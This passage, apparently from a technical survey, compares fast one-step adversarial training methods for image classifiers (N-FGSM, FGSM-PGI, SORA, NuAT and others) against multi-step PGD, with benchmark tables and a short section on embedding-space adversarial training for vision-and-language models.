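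A random start can also correct the direction of the step. In the earlier example of a wiggly loss, FGSM always stepped the wrong way. If the step starts at a random point between −0.1 and 0.1, the slope points the right way about 75% of the time. A network then gains much less from bending its loss only at the clean image.

### Wider noise without clipping

de Jorge and colleagues treated the noise as a change to the training data and not as part of the attack. Their method, N-FGSM, draws noise between −2ε and 2ε, takes an FGSM step of length ε from the noisy image, and doesn't clip the result to the budget. It needs the same two full passes as plain FGSM.

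For a positive gradient entry, the final change is uniform between −ε and 3ε, so half of the pixel values end up outside the budget. The mean squared change is the noise variance, 4ε²/3, plus the squared step, ε², which gives 7ε²/3 and a root-mean-square change of 1.53ε. Clipping would reduce the average change in the direction of the gradient sign from ε to 0.5ε, because the noise has already pushed many values beyond the budget. De Jorge and colleagues found that clipping lowered robust accuracy, and that the loss grew as the noise range widened.

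These perturbations are longer than plain FGSM's, but training remains stable. The effect of noise width is particularly hard to explain by length. With a step of 1.25ε at ε = 8/255, noise of ±0.5ε gives a root-mean-square change of 1.28ε, and training collapsed to 0%, whereas noise of ±2ε gives 1.70ε, and training reached 49.8%. Lengthening the step without adding noise always led to collapse.

One could object that length should be measured from the noisy image, where the attack computes its gradient. By that measure, N-FGSM moves each value by ε, the same as plain FGSM, and the clipped random start moves it by 0.95ε (root mean square). N-FGSM would then be consistent with a limit on how far a linear approximation stays accurate, but that limit would not explain why N-FGSM does so much better than plain FGSM.

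de Jorge and colleagues suggest that noise smooths the loss. To second order, averaging the loss over noise of variance σ² per pixel value adds ½σ² times the sum of the second derivatives, so training discourages upward bending around the image. Their plots show a nearly linear loss after N-FGSM training and a badly distorted one after the other two methods. Gaussian noise with the same variance worked equally well, so the exact distribution seems unimportant.

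| CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Random start | 46.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| N-FGSM | 48.1% | 36.4% | 27.7% |
| PGD-10 | 51.3% | 39.9% | 32.2% |

N-FGSM matched GradAlign at 8/255 with a third of the computation. It also avoided collapse at 24/255, though its robust accuracy was only 15.3%. On ImageNet at 6/255, its robust accuracy was 17.1%, against 16.5% for the random start and 0.1% for plain FGSM. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw the opposite pattern at that budget, so the outcome seems to depend on training details.

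The default settings do not suit every case. de Jorge and colleagues widened the noise to 3ε for house-number images at ε = 12/255 and to 4ε for a wide CIFAR-10 network at ε = 16/255. On ImageNet they used narrower noise, a shorter step at ε = 6/255, and a learning-rate schedule they found by accident. Longer training caused ordinary overfitting but not collapse.

### Choosing how far to step and which pixels to move

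If training fails because it only uses the full step, varying the step length is one remedy. Kim and colleagues compute the perturbation from a random start, try a few shorter versions of it, and train on the shortest one that fools the network. If none does, they use the full step. With three points to check, this takes two extra forward passes, which de Jorge and colleagues count as about one more full pass.

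The drawback is that the attack is weak. Many images need only a small change to fool the network, and training on that change gives little protection against larger ones. When de Jorge and colleagues reran the method on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was high, at 89.0% for 8/255 and 90.5% for 16/255, but accuracy under PGD was only 33.0% and 1.9%. On CIFAR-100, robustness was zero from 12/255 upwards.

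*Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* sets the step size separately for each image, with shorter steps where the gradient is large, based on its finding that images with large gradients collapse first. It builds on a method that starts each attack from the previous epoch's perturbation. In that method, longer steps brought the attack closer to PGD-10 until training collapsed. Adaptive step sizes allowed a longer average step without collapse.

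ZeroGrad, which Golgooni, Saberi and colleagues proposed in 2021, sets the gradient entries smallest in magnitude to zero before taking signs, so the step leaves the corresponding pixel values unchanged. Those entries are most likely to change sign within the ball. In the earlier example with two inputs, FGSM went to the wrong corner and gained only 0.06. Zeroing the weak second entry gives (0.1, 0) and a gain of 0.10, closer to the best possible 0.14. The method still needs two full passes, and sorting the entries adds little time.

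The same group's MultiGrad computes the gradient at three random points and moves only the values whose gradient signs agree. This tests more directly which signs are reliable, but doubles the computation to four full passes.

In reruns by de Jorge and colleagues, ZeroGrad (47.1%) and MultiGrad (47.3%) did about as well as N-FGSM at 8/255. ZeroGrad never fully collapsed on CIFAR-10, but its accuracy fell to 13.1% at 16/255, less than half of N-FGSM's, and the share of gradient entries to drop had to be tuned for each budget and dataset. MultiGrad fell to 9.6% at 14/255, and its results varied so much between runs that some had clearly collapsed. MultiGrad's three random points are apparently too few to detect every unreliable gradient sign.

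### Starting from earlier perturbations

A random starting point is safe but does little to fool the network. FGSM-PGI, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2022, stores each image's perturbation and starts from it in the next epoch. After ten epochs, a stored perturbation has had ten steps of improvement, each computed on a slightly different version of the network. The method therefore spreads a multi-step attack over many epochs, taking one step per epoch.

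*Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) reran many of these methods on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255. It trained a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs with each method and used the checkpoint that did best against PGD-10 on validation images.

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | 84.3% | 43.3% | 0.86 |
| N-FGSM | 81.2% | 45.2% | 0.58 |
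| FGSM-PGI | 81.5% | 48.4% | 0.89 |
| FGSM-UAP | 81.6% | 47.8% | 1.18 |
| NuAT | 83.0% | 47.7% | 1.36 |
| ELLE-A | 82.1% | 43.5% | 0.97 |
| PGD-10 | 81.5% | 48.3% | 2.34 |

FGSM-PGI matched PGD-10 in well under half the time. Training times are only a rough guide, since the random start and N-FGSM take the same number of passes but their times differ by half.

The main drawback of FGSM-PGI is the storage it needs. CIFAR-10 requires about 154 million stored values, which is manageable, but ImageNet would require more than 150 billion. Training also crops and flips images at random, so the stored perturbation needs the same crop and flip as its image. Because the attack used the true label to compute that perturbation, starting from it could cause label leaking.

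FGSM-UAP, from Pan, Li and Yao in 2024, reduces storage by starting from a small set of universal perturbations, each of which fools the network on many images. A universal perturbation for CIFAR-10 has only 3,072 values, however large the training set is. In You and Lee's comparison, FGSM-UAP's robustness was less than a point below FGSM-PGI's, and training took a third longer.

### Penalties on changing outputs and bending losses

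NuAT, which Sriramanan and colleagues proposed in 2021, trains on the clean loss plus a penalty on how much the attack changes the network's outputs. It puts the changes for a batch in a matrix, with one row per image, and penalises the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values. If the changes for two images are (3, 0) and (4, 0), the only non-zero singular value is 5, so the penalty is 5. If they are (3, 0) and (0, 4), the singular values are 3 and 4 and the penalty rises to 7, although the total squared change is the same. The penalty is therefore higher when the attack changes the outputs for different images in different directions.

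A penalty on how much the attack changes the model's outputs almost disappears if the one-step perturbation becomes harmless, because the outputs then barely change. de Jorge and colleagues saw this at larger budgets. NuAT with its usual random start had 50.1% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, 34.4% at 10/255 and 3.3% at 16/255. When they replaced the start with N-FGSM's wide noise, accuracy at 16/255 was 29.2%, higher than with N-FGSM alone. GAT, an older method that penalises the Euclidean size of the output change, followed the same pattern. The noise prevented the collapse, and the penalty added some robustness.

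ELLE, proposed by Rocamora and colleagues in 2024, penalises non-linearity without relying on the attack. It picks two random points in the ball and a third on the line between them. The penalty is the squared difference between the loss at the third point and the matching weighted average of the losses at the other two. This difference is zero when the loss is linear. For example, the loss δ − 10δ² is −0.2 at δ = −0.1 and 0 at δ = 0.1, so the average is −0.1. At the midpoint, δ = 0, the loss is 0, so the difference is 0.1 and the penalty is 0.01.

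ELLE compares losses, whereas GradAlign compares gradients, so ELLE avoids second derivatives but needs three more forward passes and a backward pass through each. In the comparison by You and Lee, ELLE-A, a version that adapts the penalty's strength, took 0.97 hours and GradAlign took 3.02. At 8/255, where the random start had not collapsed, ELLE-A scored only 0.2 points higher than the random start. A linearity penalty is more useful for preventing collapse on harder datasets or at larger budgets than for raising accuracy.

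### Differentiating through the step

Zhang and colleagues introduced Fast-BAT in *Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through the Lens of Bi-Level Optimization* (2022). In a bi-level problem, the solution of an inner problem depends on the outer variables. Here the perturbation depends on the weights, and Fast-BAT changes the weight update to account for this dependence.

The sign step hides this dependence, so Fast-BAT drops the sign. From a start z, its inner step maximises the linearised loss minus a charge of (λ/2)‖δ − z‖², which gives

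$$\delta=\mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\left(z+\tfrac1\lambda\,\nabla_xJ(\theta,x+z,y)\right)$$

Pixel values that stay strictly inside the budget now shift smoothly as the weights change, so the chain rule adds a term to the weight gradient. This term contains 1/λ and the mixed derivatives of the loss with respect to weights and pixels. Values at the edge of the budget contribute nothing to it. Computing the term takes an additional backward pass through the input gradient.

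It is not obvious from the formula why backpropagating through the attack should prevent collapse. The optimiser can now lower the loss by making the model resist the perturbation or by making the attack produce a weaker perturbation, and the second leads to gradient masking. Goodfellow and colleagues had also had little success backpropagating through smooth attacks.

### SORA: estimating the curvature from the weight update

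*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) sets the step length from an estimate of the loss's curvature. A test on a collapsed network trained at 8/255 motivated this method. The network's accuracy under FGSM dropped sharply for perturbations of 2/255 but stayed high for 6/255, so it had adapted to particular step lengths.

Let p be the vector of gradient signs. To second order, a step of length α along p changes the loss by α‖g‖₁ + ½α²pᵀHp. If the curvature pᵀHp is negative, this peaks at α* = −‖g‖₁/(pᵀHp). Computing H would take far too long, but comparing slopes is enough. If g′ is the gradient at the changed image, the slope along p has gone from ‖g‖₁ to p·g′, and this gives

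$$\alpha^*=\frac{\alpha}{1-r},\qquad r=\frac{p\cdot g'}{\|g\|_1}$$

In the earlier example where the loss rises by δ − 10δ², a step of 0.1 takes the slope from 1 to −1. Then r = −1 and α* = 0.05, which is exactly where the loss peaks.

The backward pass for the weight update already nearly reaches the input, so extending it by one layer gives g′ with little extra computation. Because g′ is available only after the current step, SORA averages r over recent batches and uses the average for the next step. It starts from noise of up to ε, gives each pixel value its own random step between 0 and α*, and doesn't clip the result to the perturbation limit. The algorithm still takes about two full passes.

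In practice, Teymourian and colleagues replace the α in the numerator with a constant, 0.02, and cap α* at 2ε. At ε = 8/255, the cap applies whenever r is above about 0.68. With the constant, the formula would give 0.01 in the example instead of 0.05, so it is better seen as a rule that shortens the step when the loss bends than as an estimate of the peak.

On CIFAR-10, the step stayed at the cap for nearly all of training. At the cap, SORA closely resembles N-FGSM. Both move the input by an average of ε along the gradient signs, but SORA's root-mean-square change is smaller, at 1.29ε compared with 1.53ε. The adaptive rule matters on harder data, such as the medical tissue images in PathMNIST.

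| ResNet-18 at 8/255 | PathMNIST: clean / AutoAttack | ImageNet-100: clean / AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 36.5% / 0.4% | 16.0% / 0.0% |
| N-FGSM | 74.9% / 1.9% | 49.4% / 15.5% |
| SORA | 84.9% / 35.5% | 57.3% / 18.6% |

Teymourian and colleagues gave every method one fixed configuration, which favours a method designed to adjust itself. They also tried to find better settings for several competing methods, but found none that worked well on both PathMNIST and the standard datasets.

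On PathMNIST, the full SORA method reached 45.6% accuracy under PGD-10. Accuracy fell to 17.2% without the adaptive length and to 34.1% with the step size clamped, but was still 45.4% without the random step for each pixel value. That last result is hard to reconcile with the SORA paper's claim that variety in the perturbations is essential, because removing this source of variety barely changed accuracy. PGD-10 is also a lenient test here, with accuracy about ten points higher than under AutoAttack.

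They also propose using the cosine between g and g′, called PertAlign, as a warning sign of collapse. In one plain FGSM run, it began to fall about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged. Any one-step method could compute it without extra passes and use it to trigger another remedy.

### A quadratic bound on the training loss

You and Lee leave the attack unchanged and replace the loss that the weights minimise. Cross-entropy is a smooth, convex function of the class scores, and its second derivative in any direction is at most ½. If the attack changes the scores f by Δf, then

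$$J(x+\delta)\ \le\ J(x)+\Delta f\cdot\nabla_fJ(x)+\tfrac14\|\Delta f\|_2^2$$

Training on the right-hand side lowers the clean loss, the first-order increase in loss and the overall change in the scores. Suppose the first of two classes is correct and the attack moves their scores from (2, 0) to (0.5, 1). The clean loss is 0.13, the linear term adds 0.30 and the quadratic term adds 0.81. The bound is therefore 1.24, while the true loss after the attack is 0.97. The bound also increases when the scores change without affecting the prediction. With ten classes, raising every score by 1 adds 2.5 to the bound.

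The inequality bounds the loss at the perturbation the attack found, not the worst loss in the ball. If the attack has become harmless, Δf is small and the extra terms offer no protection.

The results on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack fit this. The bound raised robust accuracy from 45.2% to 47.0% for N-FGSM, from 45.8% to 47.3% for GradAlign and from 48.3% to 49.9% for PGD-10. It made no real difference to FGSM-PGI or FGSM-UAP. With the ordinary random start, robust accuracy fell from 43.3% to 38.5% and clean accuracy from 84.3% to 71.1%. You and Lee think the bound smooths the loss around misleading perturbations. An early collapse could also explain the drop, since they kept the best checkpoint and its clean accuracy was close to that of the runs that Wong and colleagues had rescued by early stopping.

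Computing the bound also requires the scores on clean images, which increased N-FGSM's training time from 0.58 to 0.70 hours. A second version shifts gradually from the bound to the ordinary loss during training. It usually kept more clean accuracy than the first but gained less robustness, with a robust accuracy of 46.6% for N-FGSM.

### The remedies side by side

Added costs are relative to the two full passes of plain FGSM training, and budgets refer to CIFAR-10 unless the table names another dataset.

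| Remedy | What it changes | Added cost | Known failure or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Keeps the last robust weights | A short PGD test each epoch | Cuts training short |
| Random start | Noise up to ε, step 1.25ε, clipping | Almost none | Collapses at 10/255 |
| N-FGSM | Noise up to 2ε, no clipping | Almost none | 1.9% under AutoAttack on PathMNIST |
| Shortest fooling step | Length of the step | About one full pass | 1.9% under PGD at 16/255 |
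| ZeroGrad | Leaves out weak gradient entries | Sorting | Weak at large budgets; needs tuning |
| MultiGrad | Moves only values with agreeing signs | Two full passes | Some runs collapse at 14/255 |
| FGSM-PGI | Starts from the image's last perturbation | Storage for every image | Impractical storage on ImageNet |
| FGSM-UAP | Starts from shared perturbations | About a third more time than FGSM-PGI | Slightly less robust than FGSM-PGI |
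| NuAT | Penalises output changes across the batch | About 60% more time than a random start | Collapses above 8/255 without wide noise |
| ELLE | Penalises bending of the loss | Three forward passes and their backward passes | Little gain where a random start is stable |
| Fast-BAT | Differentiates through a step without signs | An extra backward pass | No effect from values at the edge of the budget |
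| SORA | Adapts the step length to curvature | Almost none | Step stays at its cap on CIFAR-10 |
| Quadratic bound | Loss used for the weight update | About 20% more time with N-FGSM | Makes random-start training worse |

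## Choosing between one inner step and many

Preventing collapse makes one-step training usable, but a longer search for the worst perturbation may still give a more robust network. The choice depends on how much time each extra step takes and how much robustness it adds.

### What a step costs

Ordinary training takes one full pass per weight update, one-step training takes two, and PGD-k takes k + 1. By this count, PGD-7 takes four times as much computation as one-step training, and PGD-10 takes five and a half times as much.

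Measured times usually differ by less. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) timed the runs in the first three rows below for *Adversarial Training for Free!*, and You and Lee timed those in the last row.

| Comparison | Ratio of passes | Ratio of times |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-2 to ordinary training, CIFAR-100 | 3 | 2.5 |
| PGD-7 to ordinary training, CIFAR-100 | 8 | 6.4 |
| PGD-7 to ordinary training, CIFAR-10 | 8 | 6.9 |
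| PGD-10 to N-FGSM, CIFAR-10 | 5.5 | 4.0 |

The CIFAR-100 training times suggest why. Ordinary training took 811 minutes, PGD-2 took 2,053 and PGD-7 took 5,157. Each attack step therefore added about 621 minutes, both for the first two steps and for the next five, which is about a quarter less than the time for ordinary updates. An attack step needs gradients only for the pixels, so it can skip those for the weights, and it uses a batch that is already loaded. At these rates, one-step training would take about 1,430 minutes, and PGD-7 would take 3.6 times as long rather than four.

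These multiples used to make the method impractical for most people on large images. Shafahi and colleagues cited an ImageNet network that another group had trained in 2019 against a 30-step attack. The training used 31 passes per update and ran on 128 graphics cards.

### What the extra steps find

Mądry and colleagues argued for several steps from the shape of the loss around an image. They ran PGD 20 times from random points in the ball and recorded the loss after each step. It rose fairly consistently and levelled off after a small number of steps. The peaks they found from 100,000 starting points had similar heights, so it hardly matters which one a search reaches. The loss dips between two peaks but stays well above its value at a random point in the ball. These findings favour a short search over a single step or a very long search. They also saw no benefit in restarting the search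 for each batch, since every epoch begins from a new random point.

Some of the damaging perturbations had a negative inner product with the gradient at the clean image. To first order, moving in such a direction lowers the loss, so a single gradient step from the clean image would never go that way. Larger perturbations were also less aligned with that gradient overall, so a single step should miss more of them at larger budgets.

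One PGD-7 network reached 45.8% accuracy under PGD-20 on CIFAR-10, but comparing it with the FGSM network from the same study exaggerates the value of the extra steps, because the FGSM network had collapsed. PGD-10 led N-FGSM, which did not collapse, by only about three points.

A small network can also fail to learn when trained against a stronger attack. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues started with a convolutional network with two filters in its first layer and four in its second, and repeatedly doubled its size. The smallest versions could learn to classify ordinary digits, but when trained with PGD they gave every image the same label. Larger networks reached a lower loss against the same attack.

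Step size limits how many steps are useful. A search that starts at one side of the ball may have to travel 2ε to reach the other, which takes 12 steps of ε/6. In *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019) trained networks with 10 to 40 steps of that size and found that the final robustness hardly changed. With 20 steps, step sizes of ε/2 and ε/4 gave the best results, and ε/8 was worse even though 20 such steps are enough to cross the ball.

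### Measuring how far the search has got

The number of steps is a crude measure of how well an attack has solved the inner problem. Wang, Ma and colleagues proposed a direct one, the first-order stationary condition (FOSC). Let g(δ) be the input gradient at the perturbed image x + δ. Then

$$c(\delta)=\max_{\|\delta'\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}(\delta'-\delta)\cdot g(\delta)=\varepsilon\|g(\delta)\|_1-\delta\cdot g(\delta)$$

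This is the most the loss could still rise if it were linear from the current point onwards. It is zero when the gradient vanishes, or when δ is at the corner that the gradient signs point to. PGD computes g(δ) at each step anyway, so the measure adds almost no work.

In the earlier example with two inputs, the loss rose by δ₁ − 0.1δ₂ + 5δ₁δ₂ and FGSM went to the wrong corner, (0.1, −0.1). The gradient there is (0.5, 0.4), so c = 0.1 × 0.9 − 0.01 = 0.08. The loss at the better corner is 0.08 higher, and c is zero there. In this example c equals the shortfall in loss exactly, because the loss is linear along the edge between the two corners. In the example where the loss rose by δ − 10δ², the full step overshoots the maximum and c is 0.2, eight times the shortfall.

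A value of zero shows only that, to first order, no allowed change to the input would increase the loss. For example, c = 0 on the flat part of max(0, θδ), where the earlier search got stuck, even though the loss there is at its minimum. The measure also shrinks with the gradient, so a very confident network can have a small c even when the attack on it is failing.

Wang, Ma and colleagues trained a small eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Using PGD-10 with steps of ε/4, they found that FOSC was much lower at epoch 10 than at epochs 60 and 100, and concluded that the network was overfitting to strong attacks early on. Small gradients at the start of training could produce the same pattern. In a more persuasive test, they replaced PGD with plain FGSM for the first 20 of 120 epochs, which improved final robustness. In other experiments, plain FGSM training collapsed around epoch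 20, so the later switch to PGD may have been important too.

They then built a schedule on this finding. The attack on each image stops once its FOSC falls below a threshold, which starts at 0.5 and decreases to zero by epoch 100. Their "curriculum" baseline instead increases the number of PGD steps during training.

| Network and training | Clean | PGD-20 | Score-gap attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, PGD-10 throughout | 66.3% | 40.0% | 36.3% |
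| Small, more steps over time | 72.4% | 40.1% | 35.8% |
| Small, FOSC threshold | 72.2% | 42.4% | 37.3% |
| Wide, PGD-7 throughout | 87.3% | 45.8% | 46.8% |
| Wide, more steps over time | 77.4% | 46.1% | 42.3% |
| Wide, FOSC threshold | 85.0% | 48.7% | 47.3% |

The attack in the last column increases the difference between the highest wrong-class score and the correct class's score. The schedule gained only half a point against this attack on the wide network, so its gain of almost three points under PGD-20 probably overstates the improvement. The small network's six-point gain in clean accuracy is consistent with the observation that small networks do poorly with strong attacks.

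There is a theoretical reason to expect precision to matter more towards the end. If the loss is strongly concave in the perturbation, with curvature of at least μ in every direction, a search that stops at FOSC τ is within √(τ/μ) of the peak. The weight update then meets the earlier condition for lowering the worst-case loss φ whenever

$$L\sqrt{\tau/\mu}<\|\nabla\varphi(\theta)\|$$

where L is again the most that the weight gradient can change per unit of distance. Each time the true gradient halves, the search has to reach a quarter of the previous FOSC. Wang, Ma and colleagues' convergence theorem has the same structure. It bounds the average squared gradient by a term that shrinks with the number of updates plus a constant, 2L²τ/μ, that only a more precise search can reduce. However, a strongly concave loss has a single peak, whereas Mądry and colleagues found many peaks around each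 image. The theory explains the pattern but does not establish it for real networks.

### Reusing each pass

Free adversarial training uses each backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation. Shafahi and colleagues repeat each batch m times to build a multi-step attack, and cut the number of epochs by the same factor so that the total number of passes is no higher than in ordinary training.

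Unlike in PGD, the weights change between attack steps, so each step uses a gradient from a slightly older network. Repeating batches also lowers clean accuracy when m is large. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, Shafahi and colleagues obtained these results with a wide network:

| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 0.0% | 780 |
| Free, m = 2 | 91.5% | 33.9% | 816 |
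| Free, m = 4 | 87.8% | 41.2% | 800 |
| Free, m = 8 | 86.0% | 46.8% | 785 |
| Free, m = 10 | 83.9% | 46.3% | 785 |
| PGD-7 | 87.3% | 45.8% | 5,418 |

On CIFAR-100, free training with m = 8 kept 25.9% accuracy under PGD-20, more than PGD-7 training (22.8%) or PGD-2 training (17.1%).

On ImageNet, free training produced a less robust ResNet-50 than PGD-2 did. At ε = 4/255, the network's accuracy under a 100-step attack was 31.8% with free training and 36.3% with PGD-2, which took 3.5 times as long. Based on the number of passes alone, PGD-2 should take three times as long. The remaining difference may arise because free training loads each batch once for four updates. Shafahi and colleagues then applied free training to a ResNet-152, which reached 36.0%. By their timings, this took about 30% less time than training the ResNet-50 with PGD-2, although a larger network also needs more computation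 every time someone uses it.

Wong and colleagues objected that "free" training was still slow. It needed over 200 epochs and more than ten hours on CIFAR-10, where ordinary training can finish in minutes. It is as fast as ordinary training only when both use the same long schedule.

### The FastAT benchmark

Papers on one-step training use different networks, schedules and tricks, which makes their results hard to compare. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, reimplemented more than twenty methods in one codebase. Every run uses 100 epochs, the same optimiser and learning-rate schedule, and only the dataset's own training images. The network is a ResNet-18 for CIFAR and a variant of it for Tiny-ImageNet. They set aside 1,000 training images for validation (2,000 for Tiny-ImageNet) and test the checkpoint that had the best PGD-10 accuracy on those validation images. They train each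 method three times with different random seeds.

The table gives mean accuracy under AutoAttack, with the standard deviation over the three runs for CIFAR-10. LIET is a 2025 method that prevents collapse by removing label information during training.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | Seconds, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.3 ± 0.3% | 1,996 | 16.6% | 14.9% |
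| Random start | 43.1 ± 5.3% | 1,902 | 21.4% | 16.3% |
| Free | 44.3 ± 0.2% | 1,979 | 21.8% | 13.5% |
| N-FGSM | 47.8 ± 0.4% | 1,941 | 24.9% | 18.8% |
| GradAlign | 48.0 ± 0.6% | 5,612 | 25.4% | 17.9% |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.9 ± 0.1% | 2,647 | 26.3% | 19.6% |
| LIET | 50.0 ± 0.2% | 2,605 | 26.6% | 19.9% |
| NuAT | 50.1 ± 0.2% | 2,937 | 14.4% | 10.2% |
| PGD | 44.3 ± 0.1% | 6,954 | 21.4% | 17.0% |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.5 ± 0.2% | 7,027 | 26.9% | 19.8% |

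Plain PGD is an unfair baseline for the six methods in the table that seem to match or beat it on CIFAR-10 in less time. Pan and Yao say they applied weight averaging to every method, yet they list PGD both with and without it. Averaging adds 6.2 points to PGD on CIFAR-10, 5.5 on CIFAR-100 and 2.7 on Tiny-ImageNet, and takes hardly any extra time. The last row is therefore the right one to compare with the one-step methods.

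In that comparison, PGD is half a point better than LIET on CIFAR-10, which is more than the variation between runs would normally produce, but it takes 2.7 times as long. PGD leads by 0.3 points on CIFAR-100, and LIET leads by 0.1 on Tiny-ImageNet, but with three runs each, neither difference is clear. N-FGSM trails PGD by 2.7 points on CIFAR-10, and LIET recovers most of that gap while taking a third more time than N-FGSM. Someone with time for only one further improvement would do better to choose a good one-step method than to add attack steps.

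NuAT scored highest of the one-step methods on CIFAR-10 but had the lowest accuracy in the table on both of the harder datasets. Free training was less accurate than plain FGSM on Tiny-ImageNet. FGSM-PGI remained accurate on the harder datasets, but its stored perturbations raised its graphics memory use on Tiny-ImageNet to 18.6 GB, compared with 4.6 GB for plain FGSM and LIET. Adding PGD steps increases computing time but not memory use.

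Choosing the best checkpoint also hides collapses. Plain FGSM scores 37.3% because the test uses weights saved before robustness disappeared. Its clean accuracy is 69.2%, 16 points below plain PGD's, as one would expect from a network saved early in training. The 5.3-point spread for the random start suggests that at least one run collapsed early enough to leave only a weak checkpoint.

Selecting a checkpoint with PGD-10 can also fail. ELLE averaged 32.5% under AutoAttack with a standard deviation of 25.3 points, which is what two runs near 47% and one near 3% would produce. Under PGD-10, it averaged 50.7% with a deviation of only 3.5 points, so all three runs must have scored above 45%. In one run, the selected checkpoint apparently had gradients that made PGD-10 overestimate its robustness.

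Pan and Yao are two of LIET's four developers, and they wrote the code for all the methods they compared it with. This may have favoured LIET, because people usually know best how to tune their own method. A separate comparison by You and Lee, in which FGSM-PGI matched PGD-10, supports the main finding without relying on LIET. Pan and Yao don't state the perturbation budget or the number of PGD steps, but their CIFAR-10 scores are close to those You and Lee obtained at 8/255.

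### Larger budgets, networks and datasets

With a larger perturbation budget, the loss can depart further from its linear approximation, so extra steps become more useful. In de Jorge and colleagues' experiments, PGD-10's lead over N-FGSM grew from 3.2 points at 8/255 to 4.5 points at 16/255. Wang, Ma and colleagues found that their schedule's advantage shrank as ε fell to 2/255.

On ImageNet, where the usual budget is 4/255, one step can be enough. Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022), in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, used FGSM with a random start for most of their training. They switched to two steps to train a network from scratch at 8/255, but returned to one step to fine-tune it at that budget.

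In a table of robust ImageNet networks in the survey *Adversarial Training* (2024), those trained with one attack step have robust accuracies of 35.5% to 44.4%, and most of those trained with two or three steps score above 48%. This is weak evidence about the effect of adding steps, because nearly all the networks in the second group have at least three times as many weights. The step counts are also uncertain. For one network from *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023), the survey lists two steps, but a table in another paper lists three.

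Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) ran a much better test in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*. They trained a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, first for a long stage on images shrunk to 112 by 112 pixels and then for a short stage on images of 224 by 224. They changed the number of attack steps in one stage at a time.

| Steps in first stage | Steps in second stage | Clean | PGD-20 |
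|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| 2 | 3 | 72.1% | 52.6% |
| 3 | 3 | 71.8% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2 | 73.2% | 52.3% |
| 1 | 1 | 75.0% | 50.6% |

Going from one step to three in the first stage doubled its computation, lowered clean accuracy and did not improve robustness. In the second stage, the same change added 1.9 points of robustness. This agrees with the 2019 result on a small CIFAR-10 network, despite the different architecture, dataset and scale. Together, the two results are good evidence for taking one step early in training and several near the end. The second stage itself was also important, because without it a network trained at 112 by 112 pixels reached only 39.3% accuracy under PGD-20.

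More data made a much bigger difference than more steps. A larger transformer trained on ImageNet alone, with two steps and then three, had 54.9% accuracy under PGD-20. Adding a web collection of over a billion images and training for longer raised this to 68.2% with the same numbers of steps. The largest network, with about a billion weights, reached 71.0% under AutoAttack at 4/255, beating the previous record of 59.6% but using about 12 times the computation. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, have since reached 71.54% by adding generated images.

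The same pattern holds on CIFAR-10. The best networks in the FastAT benchmark, which are small and use no extra data, reach about 50%. By 2024 the record was just over 70%, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), a study of how robustness grows with network size and the amount and quality of synthetic data. Part of that increase may not be real, because large synthetic training sets can closely resemble the test images, as Pan, Tang and colleagues warn in *Rethinking RobustBench* (2025).

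Recent large-scale training saves more computation by shrinking images than by cutting steps. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a robust version of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. The training had three stages, each with larger images and a longer attack than the last.

| Stage | Image width | Attack | Budget | Images seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
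| 1 | 112 | PGD-2 | 4/255 | 5.12 billion |
| 2 | 224 | PGD-3 | 4/255 | 512 million |
| 3 | 336 | PGD-4 | 8/255 | 128 million |

If a pass takes time in proportion to the number of pixels, using PGD-4 in all three stages would have required about 40% more computation, and using it on full-sized images throughout would have required almost nine times as much. Even with these savings, training took about a week on a pod of Google's TPU v4 chips.

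The resulting model classified ImageNet photographs without training on ImageNet's labels. It was right on 74.8% of clean images, and on 60.0% after two 100-step attacks at 4/255. The best earlier robust CLIP in the comparison, which had ordinary pre-training followed by brief adversarial training on ImageNet, reached 42.5%. The new model was also larger and had more varied data, so the difference cannot be attributed to the number of steps alone.

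### Models that work with language

An attacker cannot shift a word slightly along a gradient, because the result is usually not a word. However, a language model converts each word or word fragment into a list of numbers called an embedding, which can change by any amount. Adversarial training can therefore search for a damaging change to the embeddings, or to the activations that later layers compute from them. This is much easier than searching through possible sentences, but the perturbed embeddings may not correspond to any text a user could type, so resistance to them is only indirect evidence of resistance to hostile text.

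*Large-Scale Adversarial Training for Vision-and-Language Representation Learning* (2020) applies this idea to models that combine text and images. Its method, VILLA, takes several PGD steps on the embeddings, accumulates the weight gradient from every pass, and then updates the weights once. Free training also uses every pass for both the attack and the weight gradient, but it updates the weights each time. VILLA keeps the weights fixed during the search, so no attack step relies on an outdated gradient.

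VILLA also saves time by starting adversarial training late. The smaller of its two main models had 100,000 ordinary updates followed by 100,000 adversarial ones, and the larger had 425,000 followed by 75,000. If an adversarial update takes three passes, the late start reduces the total by a third for the smaller model and by 57% for the larger one, compared with adversarial training throughout. The researchers judged the models mainly by their performance on ordinary tasks, so the results do not show how many steps are needed to resist an attack.

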